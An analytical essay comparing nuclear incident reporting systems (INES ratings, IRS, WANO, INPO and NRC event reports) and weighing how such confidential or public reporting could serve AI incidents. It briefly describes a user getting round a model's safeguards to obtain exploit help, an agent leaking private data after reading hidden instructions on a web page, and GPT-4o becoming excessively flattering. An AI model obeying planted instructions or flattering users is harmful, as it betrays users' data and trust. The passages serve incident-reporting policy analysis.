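Hirsch could check the rating because it depended on one physical quantity and a published threshold. People outside the plant can't easily check the rating of a near miss, because it depends on which equipment was available and how reliable it was. Self-rating is therefore a more serious weakness at the bottom of the scale, where nearly all events fall, than at the top, which critics have focused on.

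### Ratings that arrive late or change

Fukushima did not receive its Level 7 rating until a month after the accident began, although the IAEA's target for a first international report is 24 hours. For weeks, the official rating understated the accident's severity. The delay did not in itself leave people unprotected, because the IAEA tells governments not to base evacuations or other emergency measures on INES. The rating describes what has already happened, while protective measures must anticipate what might happen next.

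The 2008 manual's rules contributed to this, because a provisional rating was likely to reflect only what had happened so far. In a developing accident, such a rating can rise repeatedly, which gives people the impression that the authorities have lost control or are hiding something.

The 2014 guidance says that a provisional rating should be the best judgement of the final outcome, and that a country should give a range or a minimum if the uncertainty is too great for that. Under this guidance, the authorities at Fukushima could have rated the event "at least Level 3" on the first day, and "at least Level 5" once it was clear that fuel had melted. Anyone who hears "at least Level 5" knows that the rating may go up, which is less clear from a provisional Level 5. This would have made the early ratings more honest but no more informative, because the authorities still had no estimate of the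 release. The IAEA also urges countries with nuclear plants to prepare models that can produce an estimate quickly, which is the only way to reduce the delay.

The INES guidance asks countries to publish early, avoid frequent changes, and issue a final rating only when they are confident it will not change. These aims are hard to combine, and in a serious accident countries will probably have to give up one of them. Revising a rating does less damage than publishing nothing for a month.

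### One level for Chernobyl and Fukushima

Level 7 has no upper limit. Estimates from April 2011 put Fukushima's release at about 7% to 12% of Chernobyl's in iodine-131 equivalent, yet both accidents are rated Level 7. This is awkward because the IAEA says a key aim of the scale's designers was to separate lesser accidents clearly from Chernobyl.

The IAEA responds that both Level 7 releases were well above the threshold for that level, and that the level indicates the severity of the event at the site. The effects on people also depend on the wind, the population nearby and the success of protective measures. The IAEA advises officials to tell the public that Level 7 does not mean a high chance of deaths from cancer. This reasonably explains why the health effects of two Level 7 accidents can differ, but not why a scale that distinguishes a release of 4,000 terabecquerels from one of 40,000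 should stop distinguishing between larger releases.

David Smythe, a British geophysicist, proposed an alternative in *Physics Today* in December 2011. He argued that INES confuses two things that seismologists keep apart. An earthquake's magnitude is its size at the source, whereas its intensity is how strongly people feel it in a given place. INES mixes releases, doses and damage inside the plant into one number. Smythe's Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale uses only the quantity released to the air outside the site:

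M = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 keeps the results in roughly the same range as INES levels. Each whole number means a release ten times larger, and there is no maximum. Applying the formula to the Japanese estimates and to the IAEA's worked examples, which it based on real accidents with slight changes, gives these results:

| Accident | Release (R) | INES level | Smythe's magnitude |
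|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | 1,300 to 2,300 | 5 | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 20,500 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | 370,000 to 630,000 | 7 | 6.9 to 7.1 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 5,400,000 | 7 | 8.0 |

On this scale Chernobyl is about one unit above Fukushima because its release was roughly ten times larger. Adding levels to INES would be clumsier. If the boundaries continued at 500,000 and 5,000,000, Chernobyl would be Level 9, while Fukushima would be Level 7 on NISA's estimate and Level 8 on the Commission's. A continuous scale avoids arguments about boundaries, because a small change in the estimate changes the result only slightly.

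Smythe's scale is better than INES for comparing large accidents after the fact, but it could not replace INES. It requires an estimate of the release, which was missing in March 2011, and it cannot rate the vast majority of events, which release nothing. A reactor whose core melted inside an intact containment would have no magnitude, although the public would want to know about it.

### Why ratings make poor statistics

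The IAEA advises against counting INES ratings to compare how safely countries run their plants, because countries differ in which minor events they announce and may disagree about whether an event is Level 0 or Level 1. Events at Level 2 and above are easier to count, but they are so few, and their number varies so much from year to year, that comparisons between countries mean little.

Counting rated events also distorts the data, because a company that publishes graphs of its events or rewards managers for having fewer of them gives its staff a reason to argue for lower ratings. The IAEA notes that arguments over whether an event is Level 0 or Level 1 can waste a lot of time, even though the message for the public in both cases is that the event was not particularly significant. Critics say that INES is a communication tool and not a scientific measure, and the IAEA readily accepts this.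 Researchers who want to estimate how often accidents happen have had to assemble their own databases.

The 2014 guidance discourages countries from using ratings to choose which events to study for lessons, because they may still learn something useful about how a plant performs from an event at Level 0 or one that INES doesn't cover.

### What a regulator knows that the public does not

A Level 2 rating means that an event was an incident, more serious than an anomaly but below the threshold for an accident. The level alone doesn't show whether a worker received too high a dose or the emergency power nearly failed, because both can be Level 2. The public announcement should also include the date, a plain description of what happened, and any exposure or protective measures.

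A regulator abroad can learn from a full IRS report why an event happened and what the operator did about it. A country that announces an event on INES within 24 hours will rarely know its root cause yet. The final rating, which can come up to six months later, could include an explanation, but the rating procedure requires only the reasons for the level.

Readers of the Blue Book can't readily match its accounts with INES announcements, because the accounts omit names and dates. Unless the national regulator publishes its own report, only registered IRS users can see in one place where an event happened, how serious it was and why it happened.

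## The case for keeping reports restricted, in nuclear power and for AI

The NEA and IAEA give two reasons for keeping IRS reports from the public. The reports are mainly useful to technical experts, and the restriction "encourages openness within the nuclear community", including openness about what a plant did after an event. The second reason is the stronger one. If it is right, countries would write less openly if the reports were published, so the public would not get the same reports that registered users read now.

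### The argument from candour

The agencies make this argument in a single sentence, but a fuller version comes from a U.S. lawsuit over similar reports. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose engineers study events at its members' plants and circulate the lessons. From 1982 INPO gave copies of its reports to the NRC, on condition that the NRC did not publish them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer organisation, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the two sides spent eight years in court. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the NRC's and INPO's reasons for secrecy.

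American operators already had to file a factual report within 30 days of discovering a reportable event, and the NRC routinely made these reports public. INPO's reports were valuable because they also explained the root causes, which often involved human error. To find those causes, INPO's engineers encouraged managers and plant staff to think aloud about what they and their colleagues had done wrong. The court compared the public reports to a hospital's record of a patient's care, and INPO's reports to the private meeting at which doctors review how a colleague handled the case.

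A frank account can hurt the people who give it. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), the D.C. Circuit noted that the NRC and INPO feared outsiders would misunderstand staff's remarks or take them out of context, and that staff would stop speaking openly if their words might embarrass colleagues or the industry. Companies and governments face similar risks. Someone suing an operator could use a written admission that managers had skipped maintenance. Competitors and investors could hold the admission against the company, and opponents of the plant could quote it when the licence comes up for renewal. A government that files an IRS report also exposes its own regulator to criticism, because the regulator was supposed to be supervising the plant.

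People who expect these consequences will write less, and readers can't easily tell what is missing because a cautious report would still arrive on time and look complete. For example, the author of the report on the flood could have described the clogged pipe but left out the belief at the plant that a minor water system had little bearing on safety. A regulator can order an operator to hand over a document, and the NRC conceded that it had the power to obtain INPO's reports, but no regulator can order people to speculate honestly about their own mistakes.

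The case for restriction is stronger for the IRS than for INPO, because the NRC had legal powers it could use if voluntary reporting failed, and the IAEA has none. When the NRC withheld INPO reports from another requester, it said that INPO supplied them voluntarily and that release would impair its ability to get more. Every IRS report is also voluntary. Supporters of restriction can add that the public loses little, since INES ratings show how serious an event was and national regulators can publish their own accounts. But regulators don't always do so. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* counted about twelve occasions in two years when the NRC issued no public notice of a problem because INPO had already alerted the industry.

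### WANO's stricter rules

WANO takes the same argument further than the IRS does. Its members include every commercial nuclear plant operator in the world. By July 2023 it had more than 125 members, with about 460 operating reactors, according to *WANO and the Commercial Nuclear Industry* (Chigusa, 2023), a presentation to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. According to the IAEA, staff from WANO's four regional centres prepare reports on significant events, which members read on a secure website.

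Every WANO member signs a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders with a legitimate reason to see WANO's information can do so if they sign one too. Peter Prozesky, WANO's chief executive in 2017, explained the rules in an interview for World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* and said they covered good findings as much as bad ones. This makes sense, because if strong plants could publish their results, people would draw conclusions about the plants that didn't.

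Under the notice printed on INPO's event reports, each recipient could make up to ten copies for its own staff and contractors. It needed INPO's agreement before passing the report to anyone else or making the contents public.

Regulators cannot join WANO, which is open only to companies that own or operate plants and to non-governmental organisations with an important influence on nuclear safety. Chigusa says that WANO has no formal relationship with regulators at global level, although its regional centres may talk to them, mainly to avoid overlapping work. A regulator checks whether a plant meets the legal standard, while WANO compares it with the best practice in the industry. A manager can therefore admit to WANO that a plant falls short of best practice without telling the regulator, which could shut it down.

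The separation is not complete. In 2021 the NEA signed a memorandum with WANO to make it easier for operators and NEA member countries to exchange information (NEA, 2021). WANO also co-sponsors the public website that carries INES ratings, according to the IAEA's statement on the site.

WANO also sends teams of staff from other plants to review a plant's performance. The IAEA runs similar reviews, called OSART missions, at the request of governments, and shares the results more openly. People in the nuclear industry can ask the IAEA for any mission results it has cleared for release, according to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). WANO keeps its own results on its members' website, so even a company building its first plant can't read them until it joins.

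After the Fukushima accident, WANO's governors debated at length whether to publish its reviews as the IAEA does. They decided to be open about how and why WANO works but to keep its findings private. Prozesky defended this by arguing that reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" about a weak plant if their words stay private, and that staff who feared publicity would hide their weaknesses. WANO relies instead on peer pressure at closed meetings, where chief executives see how the industry's plants are performing and poor performers have to face their peers.

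### The evidence on candour

Most of these claims come from people who run confidential systems, and they offer no data. The NEA and IAEA do not compare IRS reports with published ones, and Prozesky was predicting how people would behave if reviews became public. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen come closer to a comparison in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (2003). In a study for the European Commission, they judged that IAEA reviews often ended in "a quite diplomatic report" because the results tended to become public. They thought WANO's reviews could be more open, so the plant could learn more from them.

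This was the opinion of three specialists who had read WANO's documents and talked to its staff, but didn't count or score anything. Governments also have to agree to an IAEA review, which could make the reviewers diplomatic whether or not the result is published. Many plant staff saw a WANO review as one more burden, even though it was confidential. Wahlström and colleagues also mention a review of Ontario Hydro's plants in Canada in the 1990s that led the company to shut several of them for long periods. Its full text was on the company's website, so a review can be blunt even when it is public.

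The lawsuit over INPO's reports tested the claim further, because Critical Mass had a strong interest in disproving it. Critical Mass pointed out that operators' public reports often revealed human error, and that the NRC accepted them as truthful as far as they went. It also argued that an employee who admits a mistake has more to fear from the employer than from the public, and employers were already reading INPO's reports. INPO answered that its reports had never led to anyone being disciplined.

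The judge in 1990 thought that no number of witnesses could establish in advance whether disclosure would reduce candour. He ruled for the NRC because both it and INPO believed that it would. He reasoned that INPO would therefore stop sharing its reports, the NRC would have to force INPO to hand them over, and the two partners in safety would become wary of each other.

In 1991 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected this reasoning. The judges agreed that the NRC could withhold the reports if secrecy were necessary to maintain their quality, but said they had "searched the present record in vain" for evidence that it was. The record held only statements from NRC and INPO officials, which the court called self-interested speculation. No plant employee had testified, and it was unclear whether employees knew who would read their comments. The readers already included all American utilities,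 some foreign ones, suppliers and contractors. The reports did not name their sources, although an INPO executive said an informed reader could sometimes work out who they were.

The judges sent the case back to the lower court with a list of the evidence they wanted, including statements from the employees whom INPO had interviewed, but the case ended without that evidence. In 1992 the full appeals court reheard the case, cancelled the earlier decision and voted seven to four to let the NRC keep the reports secret, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). Under the court's new rule, commercial information that someone gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the giver would not customarily release it to the public. The NRC therefore no longer had to prove that publication would make anyone less frank.

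INPO's threat to stop sharing is a better argument for restriction than its prediction about employees. Both sides accepted that INPO would go on writing its reports for its members, with the same care, whatever the court decided. The 1991 judges doubted that INPO would risk its good relations with the NRC by withholding reports, and the NRC could have used its licensing powers if it had. The IAEA can't rely on either safeguard, because a country that disliked seeing its IRS reports in the newspapers could file fewer of them. The case for restricting IRS reports therefore depends mainly on keeping governments willing to report, since they do so voluntarily. It depends less on plant staff, whose employer and regulator normally know what they said before the national co-ordinator files anything.

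Researchers could test how publicity affects government reporting by checking whether countries wrote less about causes on INES rating forms after the IAEA made the forms public.

### Who proposes something similar for AI

Three proposals by researchers contain parts of the nuclear design, though none sets out a restricted exchange of reports among governments. The most detailed, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), proposes that the United States require frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models) to report incidents to a government agency. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose unacceptable risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Ortega defines an incident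 as any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

The definition covers near misses as well as harm, so it would include an AI equivalent of the weak canal embankment. Under Ortega's proposal, a developer must notify the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency may then co-ordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause with access to the model and the relevant documents, and require every developer concerned to improve its safeguards, including those that have had no incident.

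Ortega justifies each part by pointing to existing American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. His nuclear example is the NRC's rules for domestic plants, and he doesn't provide for sending reports abroad. His scheme would supply the domestic reporting that an AI version of the IRS would depend on.

In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) come closest to the nuclear combination of a public rating and a private report, but they wrote about cyber incidents, before the current generation of AI models. They suggest a simple, approximate severity scale like INES, which would omit confidential details. More sensitive information would go through a separate channel with stronger confidentiality, modelled on WANO and perhaps closed to regulators and insurers. They do not expect confidentiality alone to bring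 in enough reports, since existing databases of companies' operational losses rely on voluntary and anonymous reporting and don't claim to be complete. They therefore think broad and consistent reporting will need a legal requirement.

The third proposal starts from the existing public databases of AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, studied the two main ones, the AI Incident Database and a repository called AIAAIC, which listed 657 and 905 incidents respectively in May 2024. Anyone can submit an incident to either, but submission is voluntary and unrewarded. Four people had submitted about half the entries in the AI Incident Database, and American and European newspapers were the main sources. Agarwal and Nene found too little detail in either database to identify the causes of incidents.

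They suspect that fear of privacy breaches discourages reporting, and want reporting channels that protect privacy. They also want laws that require or encourage reporting in particular sectors, and common international rules from bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Their examples are aviation and cybersecurity. None of the three proposals uses the IRS as its model, although governments and international organisations may have drawn on it in their own plans.

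### Translating the design part by part

The table matches each part of the nuclear system with a possible AI version, and separates what researchers have proposed from what is inference.

| Part of the nuclear system | Possible version for AI | Origin of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| National co-ordinator | An official in each country's AI agency who decides which incidents to report abroad | Inference; Ortega proposes the agency, but only for use within one country |
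| One-month preliminary report | A developer's notice to its agency within 24 hours, then a short warning to other countries | Ortega proposes the notice; the warning abroad is inference |
| Main report with causes | The agency's account of what failed, why, and what developers must change | Ortega proposes the investigation and the changes; sharing the account is inference |
| Need-to-know access | Passwords for agencies and for safety staff at developers whom the agencies approve | Inference; Wheatley and colleagues propose confidential exchange for cyber incidents |
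| Annual meeting | A closed meeting where co-ordinators present recent incidents and question one another | Inference |
| Public digest | Lessons from many incidents, without developers' names or usable details of attacks | Inference |
| Public severity scale | A level and a plain description, soon after the incident | Wheatley and colleagues propose a scale for cyber incidents; Agarwal and Nene want standard severity categories for AI |

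Suppose a developer has claimed, to use one of Ortega's examples, that its model cannot help a technically able person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. A user then finds a way round the model's safeguards and gets that help. The developer would have to tell its agency within a day, even if the user never attacked anyone. The national co-ordinator would ask whether models in other countries rely on similar safeguards and, if so, send a warning. A month would probably be too long, because other people could copy the method in that time.

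The main report would follow once the agency understood the cause. The agency might find that the developer had tested its safeguards only in English, or that managers had shortened the tests to meet a launch date. The candour argument is about findings like the second, because other companies under the same pressure would learn the most from it and the developer would least want it in the press. If the reports were public, the developer's staff might tell the agency about the untested languages and leave out the launch date.

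A report that describes how the user got round the safeguards would teach others to do it. This is another reason for secrecy in this example, and one the NEA and IAEA do not give for the IRS. It does not depend on anyone's candour, so it holds even if the evidence from the INPO case is as weak as the appeal judges thought. But it justifies less secrecy, because an agency could remove the method and still publish the developer's name, the missing tests and the decision to launch early.

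The designers would also have to choose between the IRS and WANO as the model for access. If developers shared reports only among themselves, as operators do in WANO, they might be franker about management failures, but governments would learn nothing from the reports. If agencies ran the system, as regulators do with the IRS, governments could warn one another, but each developer would know that its own regulator had read its report. Ortega's proposal is already closer to the IRS model, since it would require companies to notify an agency of an incident within 24 hours.

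### A severity scale for AI incidents

Work on a public severity scale for AI incidents has barely started. Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge how serious an incident was from the information in either of the databases they studied. Their recommendations include a standard classification by severity, but they do not define any levels. Ortega's test has only two outcomes, since an event either weakens a claim in the national security case or does not.

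Wheatley and colleagues do not define levels either, but they identify a problem that any such scale would face. A scale that records only harm rates a failed attack at zero, however close it came to succeeding. Their nuclear example is Fukushima Daini, a plant near Fukushima Daiichi that the 2011 tsunami also struck. One external power line at Daini survived and the plant avoided a complete blackout, and they ask whether Daini was better or just lucky. Nuclear engineers deal with this by estimating the probability that a near miss would have become an accident, and Wheatley and colleagues think even a rough estimate of this kind would be useful for cyber incidents.

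An AI scale could borrow the three areas that INES raters consider, which would become harm to people, the escape of a dangerous capability or model from the developer's control, and the loss of safeguards where no harm followed. The national security case would help with the third, because the rater could check which claims had failed and which safeguards remained. In the invented incident, nobody was hurt and one important claim failed, so the rating would depend entirely on the lost safeguard. If the user had gone on to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm to patients would set a higher level.

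INES excludes malicious acts, so its manual would be little help in rating an event in which a system worked as designed for someone who meant to do harm.

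## The case for publishing event reports

American nuclear operators have written public reports about their own faults for more than forty years. The NRC adopted the rule requiring these reports in July 1983, and the OECD Council most likely adopted its Recommendation on the IRS the same year. The public and restricted systems have therefore run side by side for nearly all of their history.

### What American operators must publish

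The NRC calls these documents licensee event reports. The current rule appears in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. An operator has 60 days from the discovery of an event to file its report. It must report, among other things:

- any shutdown that the plant's operating limits require;
- any unplanned start of the emergency cooling;
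- any condition that could have stopped a system from shutting down the reactor, removing its heat or containing radioactive material;
- any single fault that disabled two trains of such a system.

The duty to report applies no matter how minor the component that started the trouble. A plant in the United States would have had to report the flood from the clogged pipe, because it blocked the control rods. It would probably have had to report the weak canal embankment too, as a condition that its safety analysis had not covered.

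NRC's *Information Collection* (2023) estimated that 94 licence holders would file 344 reports a year, more than four times the 80 or so that all IRS members file together. An earlier NRC notice estimated 350 reports a year from 104 licence holders, taking 28,000 hours of work, or about 80 hours per report. A still older notice estimated 1,130 reports a year from the same number of licence holders. The NRC has at times dropped reporting requirements that did little for safety, so the fall does not prove that plants became three times safer.

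The table compares what the American rule demands with what the NEA and IAEA list as the contents of an IRS main report.

| | US licensee event report | IRS main report |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Legal duty on the operator | Voluntary decision by the national co-ordinator |
| Deadline | 60 days from discovery | None mentioned |
| Narrative | Clear to an informed reader who does not know the plant | Description of what happened |
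| Failed parts | Manufacturer and model number of each | No separate item |
| Human error | Cause and circumstances of each root cause that involves human performance | Direct causes, and the root cause analysis if there is one |
| Corrective actions | Those planned, including steps to prevent similar events | Included |
| Earlier events | Similar ones known at the same plant | No separate item |
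| Lessons for others | Not required | Included |
| Questions | Name and telephone number of someone who knows the event | Through the system and its meetings |
| Readers | Anyone | Registered users |

The American rule calls for at least as much technical information as the IRS does. An engineer abroad who stocks the same pump can find its make and model without a password. The NRC's rule for advanced reactors, as published in the eCFR, repeats much of the same list, including the item on human causes.

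IRS reports have two advantages over American operators' reports. They include lessons for other plants, which American operators can leave out, and they can cover smaller faults. American operators usually don't have to report the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was working, but the NEA and IAEA encourage countries to report low-level events and near misses.

Germany also publishes events, but in less depth. Operators must notify their federal state's regulator immediately, within 24 hours, or within five working days, depending on the urgency. A federal office collects the notifications and publishes monthly and annual summaries that give each event's plant, date, INES level and a short description. These summaries are closer to INES announcements than to IRS reports. But because operators must report every event above a set threshold, outsiders can count the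 events, which they cannot do with the IRS.

### What outsiders lose when reports stay closed

When event reports are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any are missing. In the United States, operators must also notify the NRC of certain events by telephone, mostly within four or eight hours, and the NRC publishes these notices. Readers can then check two months later whether the full report arrived. (Three kinds of notice, such as those for a press release or the transfer of a contaminated worker to hospital, require no full report.) The Blue Book gives the number of reports the IRS received in a period but does not list them, so an outsider who hears of an event cannot find out whether the country where it happened reported it.

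Secrecy also excludes countries that will soon need the information, such as those building their first reactors that have not yet joined the IRS. Their engineers can read every American report, but not the IRS reports from the countries that supplied their reactors. Universities, journalists and people who live near plants are excluded permanently, because they cannot join the IRS.

The public also has an interest in events that turn out to be harmless. In *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), the NRC discussed an unplanned shutdown in 2015 of both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, which drew local press coverage. The NRC decided within about a day to send a special inspection. It said that without immediate notices of nonemergency events, it might be unable to answer the public's questions.

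### Counting accidents without official data

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, assembled one of the independent databases that researchers use in place of official records. They agreed with a newspaper's remark that it was astonishing for the IAEA to publish no historical database of INES events. They also doubted that INES ratings were fully objective, because the IAEA promotes both nuclear energy and nuclear safety.

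They searched English-language sources for phrases such as "nuclear power" near words such as "accident" or "leak". They counted any unintended event at a nuclear facility, from uranium mines to power plants, that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. This gave them 174 events from 1946 to 2014, compared with 102 in an earlier version of the dataset. They found INES ratings for only 72 of the events, including 74% of those in Western Europe and 20% of those in North America.

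For their estimates they used only events that cost at least $20 million in 2013 prices. They divided the number of events each year by the number of reactors in operation, and found that the rate had fallen since the 1970s and then settled at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. With the 388 reactors in their model, that is about one such event a year. For events after 1980, the chance that the damage exceeds x million dollars follows a simple formula:

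P(damage > x) = (x / 20)^−0.55

Each of these events has about a 12% chance of costing more than $1 billion and about a 3% chance of costing more than $10 billion. Damage ten times larger is only about three and a half times less likely, so a few disasters dominate the total. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the dataset. When Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette use a still heavier tail for the largest accidents, which they call "dragon-kings", they estimate about a 1.3% annual chance of damage on Fukushima's scale, or roughly an even chance over 50 years. They warn that these estimates are extremely uncertain.

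The gaps in the record make the results less precise and also make trends harder to interpret. The median damage fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. The study suggests this may be because the industry responded to Three Mile Island both by making plants safer and by reporting more small events. The extra reports would have lowered the median even if the plants had stayed the same. Trends in an earlier study, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), are similarly ambiguous. Its count of incidents rose from 0.55 a year before Three Mile Island to 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, but the number of reactors was also growing, and press attention probably was too. A complete official list of events above a fixed threshold would help to separate these effects.

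Several choices in the 2015 dataset are open to dispute. Each death counts as $6 million, a method that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette themselves call imperfect and controversial. Costs include evacuation, fines and lost production, so a cautious government can make an accident look larger. English-language sources may miss events outside English-speaking countries, which could explain part of the threefold difference in accident rates between regions. The paper's evidence for dragon-kings in radiation releases comes from four accidents, including Three Mile Island, where the highest possible dose off the site was tiny. The accident's high score on Smythe's magnitude scale presumably reflects noble gases, which INES counts as zero.

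Some nuclear experts reject this statistical approach because the industry fixes its weaknesses after each accident and no two reactors are quite alike. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette reply that insurers price risks for companies that also learn from their accidents, and that statistical patterns persist despite this learning. Their reply is fair for ordinary accidents but much weaker for the largest, because there have been only a handful.

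Publishing IRS reports would not by itself solve this problem, because co-ordinators choose which events to send and the standard contents do not include the cost of the damage. Researchers would gain more from a full public archive of INES ratings and from national reports like the American ones, because both have thresholds. Even without them, outsiders have made progress. Researchers at ETH Zurich, where Wheatley and Sornette worked, have since compiled a curated database of nuclear events and published a statistical analysis of 1,250 events. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) cites both.

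Open records of data breaches let researchers make predictions that anyone can check. All 50 American states require organisations to report breaches. In the second quarter of 2018, Wheatley and colleagues used the resulting data to predict how many personal records hackers would take in the second half of the year. Their median prediction was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion, and the real figure was close to the median. One success with such a wide range proves little about the model.

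### What defenders of restriction can reply

Open reporting in the United States depends on legal requirements. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to stop requiring telephone notices of non-emergency events. It argued that plants already told the NRC's resident inspectors about these events voluntarily. Eleven of the 16 public comments supported the request, and all eleven came from the Institute and reactor operators. One commenter wanted the NRC to abolish the written reports too, since operators could get the information from industry platforms.

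The NRC agreed to review the rules but refused to rely on voluntary calls, which could leave an inspector unaware until Monday that a reactor had shut down on Friday night. If companies regulated by the NRC would drop some public notices given the choice, governments might well do the same with public IRS reports. But the operators mostly complained about workload and duplication rather than embarrassment, so the episode is better evidence for making reports mandatory than for keeping them secret.

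Public reports may also include less about why people made mistakes. The American rule requires operators to describe the circumstances of human errors but does not mention management, so an operator could comply without admitting that executives had cut the maintenance budget. In their comments on the 2018 petition, operators named licensee event reports among their main sources of operating experience, but said they generally needed more information, for example from INPO's database, to decide whether an event applied to their plant and what to do about it. The NRC's summary of the comments doesn't explain what INPO's reports add. They may contain franker accounts of people's mistakes, or just more engineering detail.

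A researcher could settle much of this by taking events that have both a public and a restricted report and comparing their accounts of human and management causes. Neither the INPO lawsuit nor the NRC's review of the petition produced such a comparison. It would need to allow for timing, since early reports will contain little about causes whether they are public or restricted. When two members of the public suggested cutting the deadline for written reports from 60 days to 30, the NRC warned that it might learn less about root causes.

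One compromise would be for the IAEA to publish an IRS report, or at least link to the national one, when the operator has already published a full account at home. This would do the IRS little harm, because the argument that confidentiality encourages candour has little force for facts that are already public. The argument would still apply to anything the national co-ordinator added for foreign regulators.

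### The public AI Incident Database

AI incident reporting began with a public record, and the field still has no equivalent of the IRS. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) described the AI Incident Database, which he started with support from the Partnership on AI, an organisation that technology companies fund and govern jointly with non-profit groups. He argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. He modelled the database on American aviation databases and a public list that gives each software vulnerability a standard number. Deaths per passenger mile in air travel had fallen 81-fold since 1970, which he credited partly to shared accident records.

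The database is open because its intended readers work in many industries. McGregor imagined a manager at a social network who was about to launch automatic translation. By searching the database, the manager would learn that a man was arrested after his "good morning" post was translated as "attack them", and could then decide to label translations as machine-generated. McGregor also thought a public list would put pressure on companies, because they could no longer claim ignorance of known harms. A restricted database would not create that pressure, and most of the small firms that build on AI systems would never get access to it.

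*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counts 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports in the database on 10 March 2025. The database had grown by about 30 incidents a month since May 2024. This growth is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail, because volunteers submit what they find in the press.

Press coverage also rarely explains why a system failed. The database's editors have tried to fill the gap since 2023 by recording official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of incidents added since then have one. Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim of technical learning, but still find it useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react. Incidents with no identifiable developer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to prompt the strongest calls for legislation.

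After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, public investigators published detailed reports. Carl Macrae, a researcher outside the investigation, used these and press accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. He could learn this much because anyone could read the official findings. The American nuclear rule provides a milder form of this openness.

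Press reports are even less adequate for incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of agent failures into three types. System factors come from how a developer trained and built the agent, contextual factors from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors from how it handled information or made decisions. An investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used to tell these causes apart.

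If an AI agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions, a newspaper can report the leak. The activity log would show which page the agent had read, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text it generates before acting) might show how it interpreted the instructions. The system documentation would show whether the developer had tried to filter such text, and the tool records would show whether the agent had more access than the task required. Without this information, another developer can't tell whether to fix the filter, cut the access or retrain the model.

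Even the developer may not know what caused an incident. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might together have caused the problem. Outsiders with only press reports could not have tested that explanation.

Logs and chains of thought can contain passwords, private messages and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include only specified information, and that developers keep the rest and give it to investigators on request. An agency that received this information could publish the cause, the model and the corrective action while leaving out the user's data, much as a licensee event report describes a failed pump without reproducing the maintenance records.

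## Whether countries report what they should

Countries sent 231 reports to the IRS in 1985 and 77 in 2018. The NEA and IAEA have published annual counts for 1981 to 2018, which fell in two steps, during the 1990s and again in 2000.

| Period | Average per year | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 to 1989 | 168 | 97 (1981) | 231 (1985) |
| 1990 to 1999 | 129 | 88 (1994) | 181 (1990) |
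| 2000 to 2009 | 76 | 63 (2002) | 90 (2008) |
| 2010 to 2018 | 83 | 77 (2018) | 98 (2014) |

The yearly figures add up to 4,310, which fits the agencies' statement that the database holds more than 4,300 reports. They also match the totals in two earlier Blue Books. NEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2012) gives about 245 reports for 2009 to 2011, and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2012 to 2014 edition) gives 258. For 2015 to 2017 the yearly figures add up to 249, three more than the consultants reviewed, perhaps because a few reports arrived late. The agencies do not appear to have published a yearly count since 2018, although Kataoka describes countries as still reporting through the system.

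Eighty reports a year from 35 countries is a little over two per country. The IAEA counted 442 operational reactors in 2020, according to a summary on the energy industry website Energy Central, so the average reactor produces an IRS report once every five and a half years. American operators file about 3.7 licensee event reports a year for each licence. At that rate, the world's reactors would send the IRS about 1,600 reports a year instead of 80.

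### What the critics found

*Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay 2012), an independent study of the IAEA, called voluntary reporting a drawback of the IRS. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who taught at Carleton University in Canada, wrote that some countries report actively while others never file. He compared the 80 reports that the IRS received in 2006 with the 1,000 that WANO's similar system received. The agencies' own figure for the IRS that year is 88, so he may have used the usual round number, but WANO still received more than eleven times as many.

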